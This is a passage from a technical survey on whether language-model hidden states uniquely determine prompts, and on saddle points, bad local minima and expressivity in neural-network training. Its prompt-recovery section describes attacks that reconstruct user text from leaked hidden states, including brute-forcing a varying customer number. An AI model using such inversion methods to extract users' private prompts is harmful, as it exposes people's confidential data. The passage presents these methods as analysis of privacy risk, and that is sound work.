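For a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary item in turn to each, and compared the resulting states. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. That is ten times the number of pairs of items in Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000, so the test probably compared only continuations of the same prompt, which differ only in the last token. (For GPT-2, with about 50,000 items, the same calculation gives only 13 billion.) Such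 a test is thorough for differences in the last token but doesn't cover prompts that differ earlier and end alike.

Another of their experiments does cover these. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". After the last layer, the smallest distance between any two hidden states at the last position was 3.5 in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. Differences in the early text clearly reach the last position, at least in prompts of this length.

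Nikolaou and colleagues inspected some of the prompt pairs with the closest hidden states in the main test for Llama and Mistral. These were nearly identical pieces of Python code that typically differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

### Margins and two kinds of quantization

Von Strauss proves that the smallest disturbance that can make two states coincide is exactly half the margin, which is the smallest distance between any two states. If every state moves by less than half the margin, even the two closest can't meet, but if states can move by half the margin, the two closest can both move to the midpoint between them.

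If a computer rounds each coordinate to a multiple of δ, no coordinate moves by more than δ/2, so a state with d coordinates moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two states can therefore get closer by at most √d·δ, and rounding causes no collisions if δ is less than the margin divided by √d. Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 coordinates, so a δ below 1/64 of the margin is enough.

Von Strauss tested rounding on up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally, with 16-bit numbers, then rounded the last-position states to a coarse grid, a form of activation quantization. There were no collisions at 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

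The condition for safe rounding fits this pattern. The grid has to cover the largest coordinate R in the layer, so its step is 2R/255 at 8 bits and 2R/15 at 4 bits. Rounding is safe if R is less than about twice the margin at 8 bits, or about an eighth of the margin at 4 bits. According to von Strauss, the 8-bit condition is consistent with the measurements in every layer, and the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers where the collisions occur. The check is approximate because it uses the first percentile of nearest-neighbour distances instead of the minimum.

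The number of collisions also depends on how coarse the grid is. At 4 bits, every coordinate smaller than R/15 becomes 0, so a few unusually large coordinates can cause many of the others to be rounded to 0. Von Strauss points out that using separate scales for different coordinates, or ignoring outliers when setting the scale, could reduce this loss. A well-designed 4-bit format might therefore produce far fewer collisions.

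Weight quantization has a different effect. It replaces the network with another one whose weights lie on a coarse grid, but that network usually still computes its states with 16 or 32 bits. Activation quantization merges all states that round to the same grid point, whereas rounding the weights has no such direct effect. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. They also write that quantization "more than doubles the minimum distance" between states. These are their results for the last layer:

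| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 4-bit distance relative to 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 | 1.8 times |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 | 1.5 times |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 | 2.1 times |

The claim is true for 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights it holds only for Phi-4-mini. Elsewhere, the paper gives different unquantized distances: 0.620 for Llama, 1.274 for Mistral and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini. Compared with these, the 4-bit distance is more than three times as large for Llama but only 37% larger for Mistral.

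Larger distances don't necessarily make states easier to distinguish, either. If a network multiplied all its states by ten, the distances would grow tenfold, but so would the floating-point rounding errors. Von Strauss therefore also divides the margin by the average length of the states. The raw margins grow with depth, but the normalized ones stay roughly constant. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, the normalized margin stayed near 0.2 throughout training, so training showed no sign of pushing this model toward collisions.

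Von Strauss also measures a co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest ratio of the distance between two states to the number of positions at which their prompts differ. The measured values fell as prompts got longer, and von Strauss concludes that longer contexts bring models closer to practical non-invertibility on hard pairs. But the estimate comes from randomly chosen pairs, and two random texts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position. The ratio for such pairs is roughly the distance divided by the prompt length, so it falls as prompts get longer even if the distances don't change. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about long prompts that differ in only one token.

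### More prompts than states

A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16.97 bits. Distinguishing all prompts of 3,862 tokens therefore takes just under 65,536 bits, and distinguishing all prompts of 3,863 tokens takes more. At any length of 3,863 tokens or more, some prompts must share a final state, whatever the model's weights or training.

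| Model and format of the state | Bits per state | Greatest length at which all prompts could have different states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 65,536 | 3,862 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 bits | 32,768 | 1,931 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 16,384 | 965 tokens |
| GPT-2 Small, 32 bits | 24,576 | 1,573 tokens |
| GPT-2 Small, 16 bits | 12,288 | 786 tokens |

GPT-2 Small accepts at most 1,024 tokens. At 16 bits, it has more possible prompts than hidden states, so some prompts must share a state. At 32 bits, there are enough states that counting alone doesn't rule out a different one for every prompt. Llama-3.1 accepts about 131,000 tokens, and at that length there are on average more than 10^600,000 prompts for every possible 16-bit state.

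The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes real numbers with infinitely many digits, and even one such number can distinguish any finite number of prompts. But if "all prompts" includes everything the model accepts, the problem makes the theorem's conclusion false for Llama-3.1 as people run it.

If the states of long prompts were spread evenly over all 2^65,536 possibilities, two randomly chosen prompts would collide with a probability of about 10^−19,728. A test of 5 billion random pairs would then almost certainly find no collisions, even at lengths where they must exist. Most of the prompts that must collide are meaningless strings of tokens. Ordinary text is much more predictable than random tokens, so there are far fewer ordinary texts of a given length. If ordinary text carried 3 bits of information per token, the counting argument would guarantee collisions between ordinary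 texts only above about 21,800 tokens.

A large number of possible states also doesn't guarantee that prompts won't collide, because the states of real prompts are far from evenly spread. In von Strauss's experiment, rounding each coordinate to 4 bits caused collisions even though each state had 16,384 bits and 17 bits are enough to give 100,000 prompts distinct labels.

When two prompts share a final state, the model must give them the same next-token probabilities. Its later predictions can still differ, because later tokens attend to the stored keys and values of all earlier positions, which grow in number with the prompt's length.

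### Long prompts that nearly coincide

Counting shows that collisions exist but not which prompts collide. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) identified candidate pairs in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. Each pair consists of a prompt and the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that if the influence of position fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer. They call this representational collapse.

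This happens because attention computes averages. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start token with value 0 and n copies of a token with value 1. Its output is n/(n + 1), which is different for every n, so in exact arithmetic the output determines the number of copies. But bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so the outputs for 18 and 19 copies both round to 243/256, and the output for 511 or more copies rounds to 1. With 32-bit numbers, the outputs for n and n + 1 copies stay different up to about 4,000 copies.

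This example satisfies both theorems, since the exact outputs always differ but become arbitrarily close. A real model can keep them further apart than one head that spreads its attention evenly, but Barbero and colleagues measured the same effect in the language model Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a row of ones, and compared its final states for rows whose lengths differed by one digit. At about 50 digits, the difference between the states was near the limit of machine precision. It shrank more slowly when the digits were chosen randomly. When the task was to copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

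Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, without examining its internal states. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. They explain this with a second theorem, which bounds how strongly each token can influence the final state by adding up the paths along which its information can travel. An early token has many paths because every later position can pass its information on, while the last token can act only through its own position.

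The answers improved considerably when the prompt hinted that the digit was not necessarily a one and that the model should check carefully. At those lengths, then, the model still had access to the information but often failed to use it. Collapsing states may contribute to such errors, but the experiments with Gemini don't show that they are the main cause.

Nikolaou and colleagues later plotted the distances between states against prompt length for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. The smallest distance rose over the first tokens and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that collisions are unlikely at any length. But they used ordinary prompts, few of which end in a long run of a single token. Their closest pairs, pieces of code with extra line breaks, resemble the pairs for which Barbero and colleagues predict collapse. The states in these code pairs were still more than 1 apart, but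 the runs of line breaks were short. Testing long runs of repeated tokens would therefore be a better way to find a model's true margin than sampling more ordinary text.

### Recovering the prompt

An injective function has an inverse, but computing the inverse may be very hard. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt using the model's weights and the hidden states of every position at some layer. Because it needs all of those states, it does not show that the prompt can be recovered from the last one alone, although many readers take it as proof of that.

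SipIt recovers the prompt one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. To save time, SipIt uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first.

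SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method that Nikolaou and colleagues adapted for comparison, recovered none of the prompts. SipIt also recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts tested on each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but there was no noise if the search ran the same quantized model that produced the states.

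SipIt needs much less than the theorem guarantees. At each position it already has the earlier tokens, so it only has to distinguish continuations that differ in the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means extracting 17 bits from a state that holds 65,536. The counting limit doesn't apply, because every additional token comes with an additional state. Because SipIt uses the states at all positions, its perfect record isn't evidence that the last state alone determines the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies gradient-based methods that also use the states at all positions. In this setting, the theorem guarantees a single correct answer, and the only remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

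Finding a prompt from its last-position state alone is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues say that it is possible in principle but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the inverse from 640,000 Wikipedia passages. They trained an adapter, a small network that converts a last-position state from one language model into inputs for a second model, which then writes out the text.

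For passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered roughly half of the words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. With a smaller Llama model, it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens. The method recovered the general topic better than the wording. For example, it reconstructed a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards as a list of 14 films submitted to the 80th. Performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues paired the hidden states with unrelated passages during training, so the second model wasn't simply guessing plausible text.

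These scores are a lower limit on what can be recovered. A better method might recover much more, especially from short prompts, where the states have ample room for every word. But the best recovery from a single state so far falls well short of the exact recovery that the theorem allows.

### Information that a reader can use

The gap arises because the theorem only concerns whether information is present. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that also takes the reader's abilities into account, called usable information. Suppose a reader wants to predict Y and can only use predictors from some family F, such as linear functions. Let H_F(Y) be the lowest average number of bits that a predictor in F needs to encode Y without seeing the state X, and let H_F(Y|X) be the lowest number when it does see X. The usable information is

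H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X).

For example, let X consist of two random bits, and let Y be 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. X determines Y completely, but a linear predictor can't do better than guessing. X therefore contains 0 bits of usable information about Y for a linear predictor, but 1 bit for a predictor with a hidden layer. Computation can increase usable information: if a later layer computes Y and stores it in a separate coordinate, even a linear predictor can read it. Two layers can therefore both be injective and still differ greatly in how much usable information they contain for the same predictor.

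This matters for probing, in which researchers train a simple predictor, or probe, to read some property of the prompt from a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true in exact arithmetic, where a failed probe shows only that probes of that kind can't use the information. With finite precision, the information is sometimes missing. If long rows with different numbers of ones led to the same 16-bit state, no probe could recover the number from that state.

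"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" also argues that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, which seems too strong. If every prompt has its own hidden state, every property of the prompt is a function of that state, including properties the model never computes, and a sufficiently powerful probe could read any of them. This is true even of an untrained network, since the theorem also applies to random initial weights. A probe's success is therefore informative only if the probe is simple enough that it could have failed.

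Injectivity also doesn't imply that the model uses all the information in its hidden state. In the test with the quick brown fox, the final states of different prompts were at least 3.5 apart, yet the next word was always "dog", so the states preserved information about the Wikipedia passages that didn't affect the model's choice. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its states and observe how the output changes. Some interpretability arguments assume injectivity, and they also have to distinguish the information a state contains from the information the model uses.

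The privacy claims are better supported. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that systems that store or transmit them should have the same data-protection obligations as systems that handle the text. Their experiments support the factual part of this claim when the states at all positions are available. Anyone with the model's weights and sufficiently precise states can then recover a short prompt exactly in minutes on a single GPU.

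Recovering a prompt from hidden states is a realistic threat. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that divide a model's layers among several participants. Each participant receives hidden states from the previous one without seeing the user's text, and these systems mostly run models with public weights. An attack is much more effective with the hidden states than with the model's answers. In the paper's tests, an existing method that reconstructs prompts from answers recovered only 4% of user prompts exactly and none of the system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model.

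If only the last state leaks, it is an exaggeration to say that the system is handling the user's verbatim text, at least for long prompts and with current methods. But a leak can be serious without revealing every word. When Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on summaries of clinical cases, it recovered part of the medical context, although it sometimes invented details.

An attacker who already knows most of the prompt can test every possibility for the rest. Suppose a company sends a standard letter to a language model and only a six-digit customer number varies. The attacker can run the model on all million versions and choose the one whose final state is closest to the leaked state. This attack doesn't require a general method for recovering prompts from states. It works if the distances between the million states are more than twice as large as the differences caused by rounding,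 batch size and hardware, so the user's protection depends on the margin between the states.

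## Loss landscapes, saddle points and bad local minima

Genericity theorems also offer an explanation of why training works. A network's loss is nonconvex, so gradient descent could stop at weights where the loss is still high. Some theorems show that gradient descent avoids saddle points from almost all starting weights. Others show that, for almost all data sets, the loss has no bad local minima.

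A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stays there if it arrives. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss. A local minimum is bad if some more distant setting has a lower loss. A critical point is a saddle point if some settings arbitrarily close to it have a lower loss and others a higher one. A strict saddle is a critical point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction, so the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue.

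### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

The function x²/2 − y²/2 has a strict saddle at (0, 0). A gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η, so y grows unless it is exactly zero. Only starting points on the line y = 0, which has zero area, lead to the saddle.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved more generally that gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. The result holds when the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, the loss has continuous second derivatives, its curvature never exceeds some number L in absolute value, and the step size is below 1/L.

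The proof starts with a small neighbourhood of the saddle. All points that stay in it forever lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of directions in which the loss does not curve downward. The loss curves downward in at least one direction, so the surface has a lower dimension than the full space and is a null set. Any starting point that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of steps. Because η is below 1/L, each step is a smooth invertible map, so for each k the starting points that land on the surface after k steps form a null set. The union of these sets over all k is also null, because there are countably many of them.

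The 2016 theorem covers only countably many saddles, but symmetries can turn a network's saddles into continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras removed this restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016). *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) also removed it and covered several other training methods. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows step sizes up to 2/L if the points where the step map is not invertible have measure zero and include no saddles.

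The bound on curvature is a bigger problem for neural networks. Even the two-parameter loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a second derivative of w₂² with respect to w₁, which has no upper limit, so no step size meets the original theorem's condition. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar point out that deep ReLU networks with the usual classification loss violate the assumption too. They prove, without any bound on curvature, that gradient steps are non-singular for almost all step sizes, which is what the second half of the proof needs. They add that one still has to show that the saddles themselves form a null set, which Cooper has done for overparameterized networks with smooth activations.

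Non-singularity also implies that almost no starting point leads to a minimum so sharp that its curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step near such a minimum overshoots it and lands further away on the other side.

### How long the escape takes

None of these theorems limits the time that gradient descent spends near a saddle. With a step size of 0.01, y grows by 1% per step, so a run that starts at y = 10^−8 takes about 1,850 steps to reach y = 1. Making the starting value ten times smaller adds about 231 steps. If the starting value comes from a standard Gaussian, the median escape takes about 40 steps, and the chance that it takes more than 1,850 is about 8 × 10^−9. A single saddle of this kind therefore adds very little time to a randomly started run.

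However, y may have a very different distribution when gradient descent reaches the saddle than it had at the start. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables where gradient descent passes d strict saddles in a row. While the first coordinate grows to leave the first saddle, the second shrinks, so it is tiny on arrival at the second saddle, where it has to grow. The third coordinate shrinks during both stages, so it is even smaller when gradient descent reaches the third saddle.

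If the function is Lx² along a shrinking coordinate and −γx² along a growing one, the total time gradient descent has taken when it leaves each saddle is at least (L + γ)/γ times the total when it left the one before. Du and colleagues use L = 2.72 and γ = 1 in their proof, so the factor is about 3.7. Passing ten saddles then takes at least about 140,000 times as long as passing the first, and passing fifty takes at least about 10^28 times as long. The starting points from which gradient descent never escapes have measure zero, but when the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube, gradient descent still stays far from every local minimum for exponentially many steps with probability one.

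Finite precision can make this worse. At the step size in Du and colleagues' experiments, a coordinate that has not yet started to grow halves at every step. A 32-bit floating-point number becomes exactly 0 after about 150 halvings, and with ten saddles in a row, some coordinates would have to shrink for many more steps than that. Gradient descent would then reach the null set exactly and stay at a saddle forever.

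Adding a small random shift whenever the gradient is small solves the problem. The algorithm then leaves each saddle in about the same time and needs only polynomially many steps in total. Du and colleagues expect ordinary SGD to be exponentially slow in the worst case unless its noise acts in every direction. The noise doesn't always do so. On invariant sets it vanishes in some directions, such as the one that would separate two identical neurons.

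Du and colleagues designed their function to be difficult, and nobody has shown that the loss of a real network contains such a chain. They also mention a matrix problem where gradient descent provably stays away from all saddles. But *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) presents a function of only two variables with exponential escape time. A theorem about almost all starting points therefore can't by itself explain why training finishes in a reasonable number of steps.

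### Saddles that are not strict

If a saddle isn't strict, it can attract a set of starting points with positive volume. The function x²/2 + y³/3 has a critical point at (0, 0), where the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. This point is a saddle because the function is negative when x = 0 and y is small and negative. But from any small positive y, each gradient step subtracts ηy², so y decreases towards 0 and never passes it. About half of the nearby starting points therefore converge to this saddle.

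Deep networks have saddles that are not strict, meaning that the loss has no direction of downward curvature there. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) studies networks without activation functions, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. With squared loss and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of such a network is global. All saddles are strict when the network has one hidden layer, but some are not when it has two or more.

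The simplest case is a network with one weight per layer, trained to output 1 for the input 1. With two weights the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the curvatures at zero are 1 and −1. With three weights it is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and every second derivative at zero is 0. If all weights start at the same small positive value w and the learning rate is η, they grow by about ηw per step in the first network but only by about ηw² in the second. With η = 0.01 and weights starting at 0.01, they reach 0.5 after about 400 steps with two layers and about 9,800 with three. If they start at 10^−8, they need about 1,800 steps with two layers and 10 billion with three.

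Kawaguchi extends these results to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. On average, the network then behaves like one without activations. This assumption removes ReLU's main effect, which is to respond differently to different inputs, and Kawaguchi calls an earlier version of it unrealistic. In their review, Huang and Deng describe saddles without downward curvature as a possible obstacle in deeper networks. They also note that older arguments for the rarity of bad local minima, which borrow from the physics of disordered magnets, rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical architectures.

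### Theorems that exclude bad local minima

Gradient descent may avoid every saddle and still end in a bad local minimum. In *No bad local minima*, Soudry and Carmon (2016) tried to rule this out for almost all data sets. They considered a network with one output, squared loss, no biases and leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative numbers by a fixed nonzero slope instead of setting them to zero. They also multiplied each neuron's output by a separate random number for each training example, much like dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training.

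Suppose the network has d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d₁ neurons and N training examples, with N at most d₀d₁. Near any weights where the loss is differentiable, every neuron keeps the same slope on every example. The network's outputs on the training data are then linear in d₀d₁ quantities, the products of incoming and outgoing weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives the equation

Ge = 0,

where e is the list of the N errors and G is a matrix with d₀d₁ rows and N columns. If the columns of G are linearly independent, all the errors must be zero. For each pattern of slopes, this independence fails only for a null set of inputs and multipliers, and there are finitely many patterns. So for almost all inputs and multipliers, every differentiable local minimum fits the training data perfectly.

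The random multipliers matter because the conclusion can fail without them. An ordinary network has all its multipliers equal to 1, which is a single point in the space of multipliers and therefore a null set. For example, two leaky ReLU neurons can exactly fit the targets 0, 1 and 0 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with a constant 1 as a second input to serve as a bias. But if both neurons are active on all three examples, the output is a straight line on the data, and it stays straight under small changes to the weights. The best-fitting line is flat at a height of 1/3, so any such weights that produce it are a bad local minimum.

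If the multipliers differ from 1 by one part in a million, the theorem applies and these weights are no longer a local minimum. But the slope leading away from them is only of order 10^−6, so it would hardly affect training. The theorem also requires the multipliers to stay fixed, while real dropout draws new ones at every step. Soudry and Carmon describe dropout as purely a proof strategy and note that the result isn't guaranteed without it.

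Their experiments support the practical claim better than the theorem does. They trained ordinary ReLU networks without dropout on random data and on subsets of MNIST, with d inputs and d neurons in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the training error fell to zero once d² was at least N, as the theorem predicts. The matrix G always had independent columns in these runs, but sometimes didn't in networks with fewer than about 20 neurons per layer. In some runs, a neuron's input shrank to about 10^−16, which suggests training may also converge to corners of the loss, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

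For deeper networks, the guarantee applies only if one fixes random weights in the lower layers and trains the last two.

### Wide networks and identical neurons

A simpler argument applies when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The outputs of these neurons form a matrix H with one row per training example. If the activation is analytic, the rows of H are independent for almost all weights in the lower layers. The gradient for the outgoing weights is zero only if Hᵀe = 0, where e is the vector of errors on the training examples. If the rows of H are independent, this implies e = 0, so every such critical point fits the data perfectly. Nguyen and Hein proved a more general version in 2017, in which the wide layer can come earlier if no later layer is wider than the one before it and the critical point isn't degenerate.

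But a local minimum can lie in the null set where the rows of H are dependent, because it is not a random setting of the weights. For example, suppose a network of tanh neurons without biases has to map the inputs 1, 2 and 3 to about 0.65, 1.36 and 0.70. Three neurons are enough for an exact fit. If every neuron has an incoming weight of about 1, and the outgoing weights are positive and add up to about 1, the outputs are about 0.76, 0.96 and 1.00. Making the incoming weights slightly different from one another lowers all three outputs. This raises the error at the middle point, where the output is already too low, by more than it reduces the error at the other two. These weights are a bad local minimum at any width from three neurons up.

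The minimum also persists under small changes to the targets, so it exists for a set of data with positive volume. Ding, Li and Sun proved in 2019 that networks of any width can have such minima for a very large class of activation functions. It is therefore false that all sufficiently wide networks with smooth activations are free of bad local minima on almost all data.

The example also shows why width might still help. We can leave the minimum without increasing the loss. We first transfer one neuron's outgoing weight to the others, so that its own becomes zero, and then change its incoming weight, which no longer affects the output. At most values of this incoming weight, we can then lower the loss by moving the outgoing weight away from zero. Gradient descent won't take this path, because the gradient is zero along the first part of it. But a random start is very unlikely to put a million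 neurons close together.

ReLU networks have bad minima similar to the one in the straight-line example. If all neurons are active on all the data, the network is linear on that data, and the best linear fit is a local minimum at any width and depth. Goldblum and colleagues proved in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2020) that bad local minima are widespread in network loss landscapes, and used their theory to find examples. Minima where every neuron is active are hard to reach by accident. Under a symmetric initial distribution, a neuron in the first hidden layer is active on a given input with probability one half, so the probability that 1,000 such neurons are all active on it is about 10^−301.

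### Bad minima that training does reach

Other bad minima are easy to reach. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) trains one network to match another on Gaussian inputs. The target network is a sum of k ReLU neurons with orthonormal weight vectors, and the learner is a sum of n ReLU neurons. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so the bad minima can't be caused by a small or unrepresentative data set.

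They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20. When a run stopped at a high loss, they used exact arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay within about 2 × 10^−6 of the stopping point. These are the shares of runs that ended at a bad local minimum:

| Neurons in the target | Learner of the same size | Learner with one extra neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
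| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

The loss curves upward in every direction at these minima, so each one attracts a set of starting points with positive volume. The result is itself a kind of genericity theorem, because if the target's weight vectors are random Gaussians, the probability that bad minima exist approaches one exponentially fast as the input dimension grows.

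With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck. This is encouraging, but the experiment stopped at 20 neurons, and the values in the last column of the table rise steeply. Safran and Shamir leave open whether larger networks with two extra neurons have bad minima.

At k = 20, the average loss at these minima was 0.033. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 3.4, so the trapped networks still remove about 99% of that loss. A theorem that classifies minima only as global or not global does not distinguish this outcome from a complete failure to learn.

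### Removing bad minima on paper

Adding a single neuron can remove every bad local minimum from a loss. Let the original network have errors eᵢ on distinct training inputs xᵢ. The construction adds a neuron with output a·exp(v·x + b) to the network and a penalty λa² to the squared loss. At any critical point, the derivative with respect to b is zero, and so is a times the derivative with respect to a. These two expressions differ by 2λa², so a = 0 and the new neuron outputs zero.

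When a = 0, changing v does not affect the loss, so if a point is a local minimum, the points with slightly different v are local minima too. The derivative with respect to a must be zero at all of them, so the sum of eᵢexp(v·xᵢ + b) is zero for every v in a small region. The sum is then zero for every v, by the lemma on analytic functions, and this is possible only if every error is zero. The original network therefore fits the data perfectly at every local minimum of the enlarged network.

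This sounds like a solution to the problem of training, but it isn't. In *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes Without Even Adding an Extra Unit* (2019), Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi showed that the trick has nothing to do with neural networks. For any loss L(θ) that is never negative, they consider

L(θ)(1 + (a·exp(b) − 1)²) + λa².

The same calculation shows that every critical point has a = 0 and L(θ) = 0. If θ is stuck at a bad local minimum of L, training can still reduce the new loss by increasing b and shrinking a so that a·exp(b) stays near 1. The penalty then falls towards zero, but L(θ) doesn't improve. The bad local minimum has moved to infinity, and training keeps drifting towards it.

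If L is the constant 1, the new loss has no local minima, although there is nothing to learn. The absence of bad local minima is therefore weak evidence that a network is trainable, unless one also shows that the weights stay bounded and training progresses at a reasonable rate.

### The set of perfect fits

When a network can fit its data exactly, the weights that do so generally form a large surface. Cooper proved that for a sufficiently wide network with smooth activations, p weights and m data points with one numerical target each, this surface generically has dimension p − m.

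The proof uses the map F from the weights to the network's m outputs on the training inputs. A perfect fit is a solution of F(w) = y, where y is the list of targets. If the matrix of first derivatives of F has rank m at every solution, the m equations are independent near each solution, and each removes one dimension from the p-dimensional weight space. Sard's theorem says that for a smooth map, the values y for which this rank condition fails at some solution form a set of measure zero. So for almost all targets, the set of perfect fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − m, and Cooper's assumption about width ensures that it isn't empty.

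A network with two weights, input 1 and output w₁w₂ fits a target y perfectly when w₁w₂ = y. For any y other than 0, the solutions form a smooth curve with two branches, and for y = 0 they form two crossing lines. The crossing is the kind of singular point that matters in singular learning theory, and Sard's theorem implies that almost all targets have no such point. But for y = 10^−12, the two branches come within about 3 × 10^−6 of each other, so a realistic measurement of the loss could hardly distinguish this curve from the crossing lines.

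Real targets often aren't generic, either. In classification, they are usually lists of zeros and ones, which form a finite set. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar consider it reasonable to treat noisy data as generic, but that assumption suits measurements better than labels.

The formula also applies only when there are more weights than equations. The image classifier AlexNet has 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, so with one numerical target per image, the set of perfect fits would have dimension 58.8 million. But AlexNet has 1,000 outputs per image, and matching a separate target for each would take 1.2 billion equations. That is far more than the number of weights, so almost all choices of targets would have no solution. Chen and Moore (2025) describe this contrast in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*. They also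 note that networks with too few weights to fit generic data can still fit data that fall into tight clusters, so here it helps that real data are not generic.

For networks with more input dimensions than training examples, Chen and Moore construct a perfect fit for generic data without training. The first layer fits the data by ordinary linear regression, and the other layers only have to avoid destroying the result. They call a deep network "massive overkill" in this setting. They also find that depth can make training harder, because the gradient can include the activation function's slope as a factor once per layer. If that slope is 0.01 at the inputs the neurons receive, ten layers can shrink the gradient by a factor of 10^20, even though a perfect fit exists.

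*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar construction for ReLU networks and tests the theory on MNIST. The construction requires the training images, as vectors of pixels, to be linearly independent. Each image has 784 pixels, so at most 784 of the 60,000 training images can be linearly independent. A generic set of 784 images would be, but the corner pixels are black, and therefore zero, in every MNIST image, so any 784 of the real images are linearly dependent.

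## What almost all networks can and cannot compute

An architecture's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute with some setting of the weights, and it determines whether a network can fit its data at all. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough neurons, so the interesting question is how many it needs. A depth separation is a proof that a small deep network computes a function that a shallow network could match only with exponentially more neurons.

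Most depth separations concern a few specially constructed functions. Cohen and colleagues proved one for almost all weights.

### A depth separation for almost all weights

Their theorem is about convolutional arithmetic circuits, which combine the parts of an image by multiplying numbers and don't use ReLU. Such a network divides its input into N patches x₁, …, x_N and computes M features f₁, …, f_M of each patch. Its output is

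Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) · f_{d₁}(x₁) ⋯ f_{d_N}(x_N),

where the sum runs over all ways of choosing one feature per patch. The M^N coefficients form an array with N indices, called a tensor, and the weights of the later layers determine its entries.

In the shallow version, each hidden channel takes a weighted sum of the features at each of the N patches and multiplies the results. It contributes a rank-one tensor, in which every entry is a product of N numbers, one for each index. The CP-rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it, so it is the number of channels a shallow network needs to produce that tensor. The deep version multiplies only neighbouring pairs, mixes the channels, and repeats until one region is left, which takes log₂N layers.

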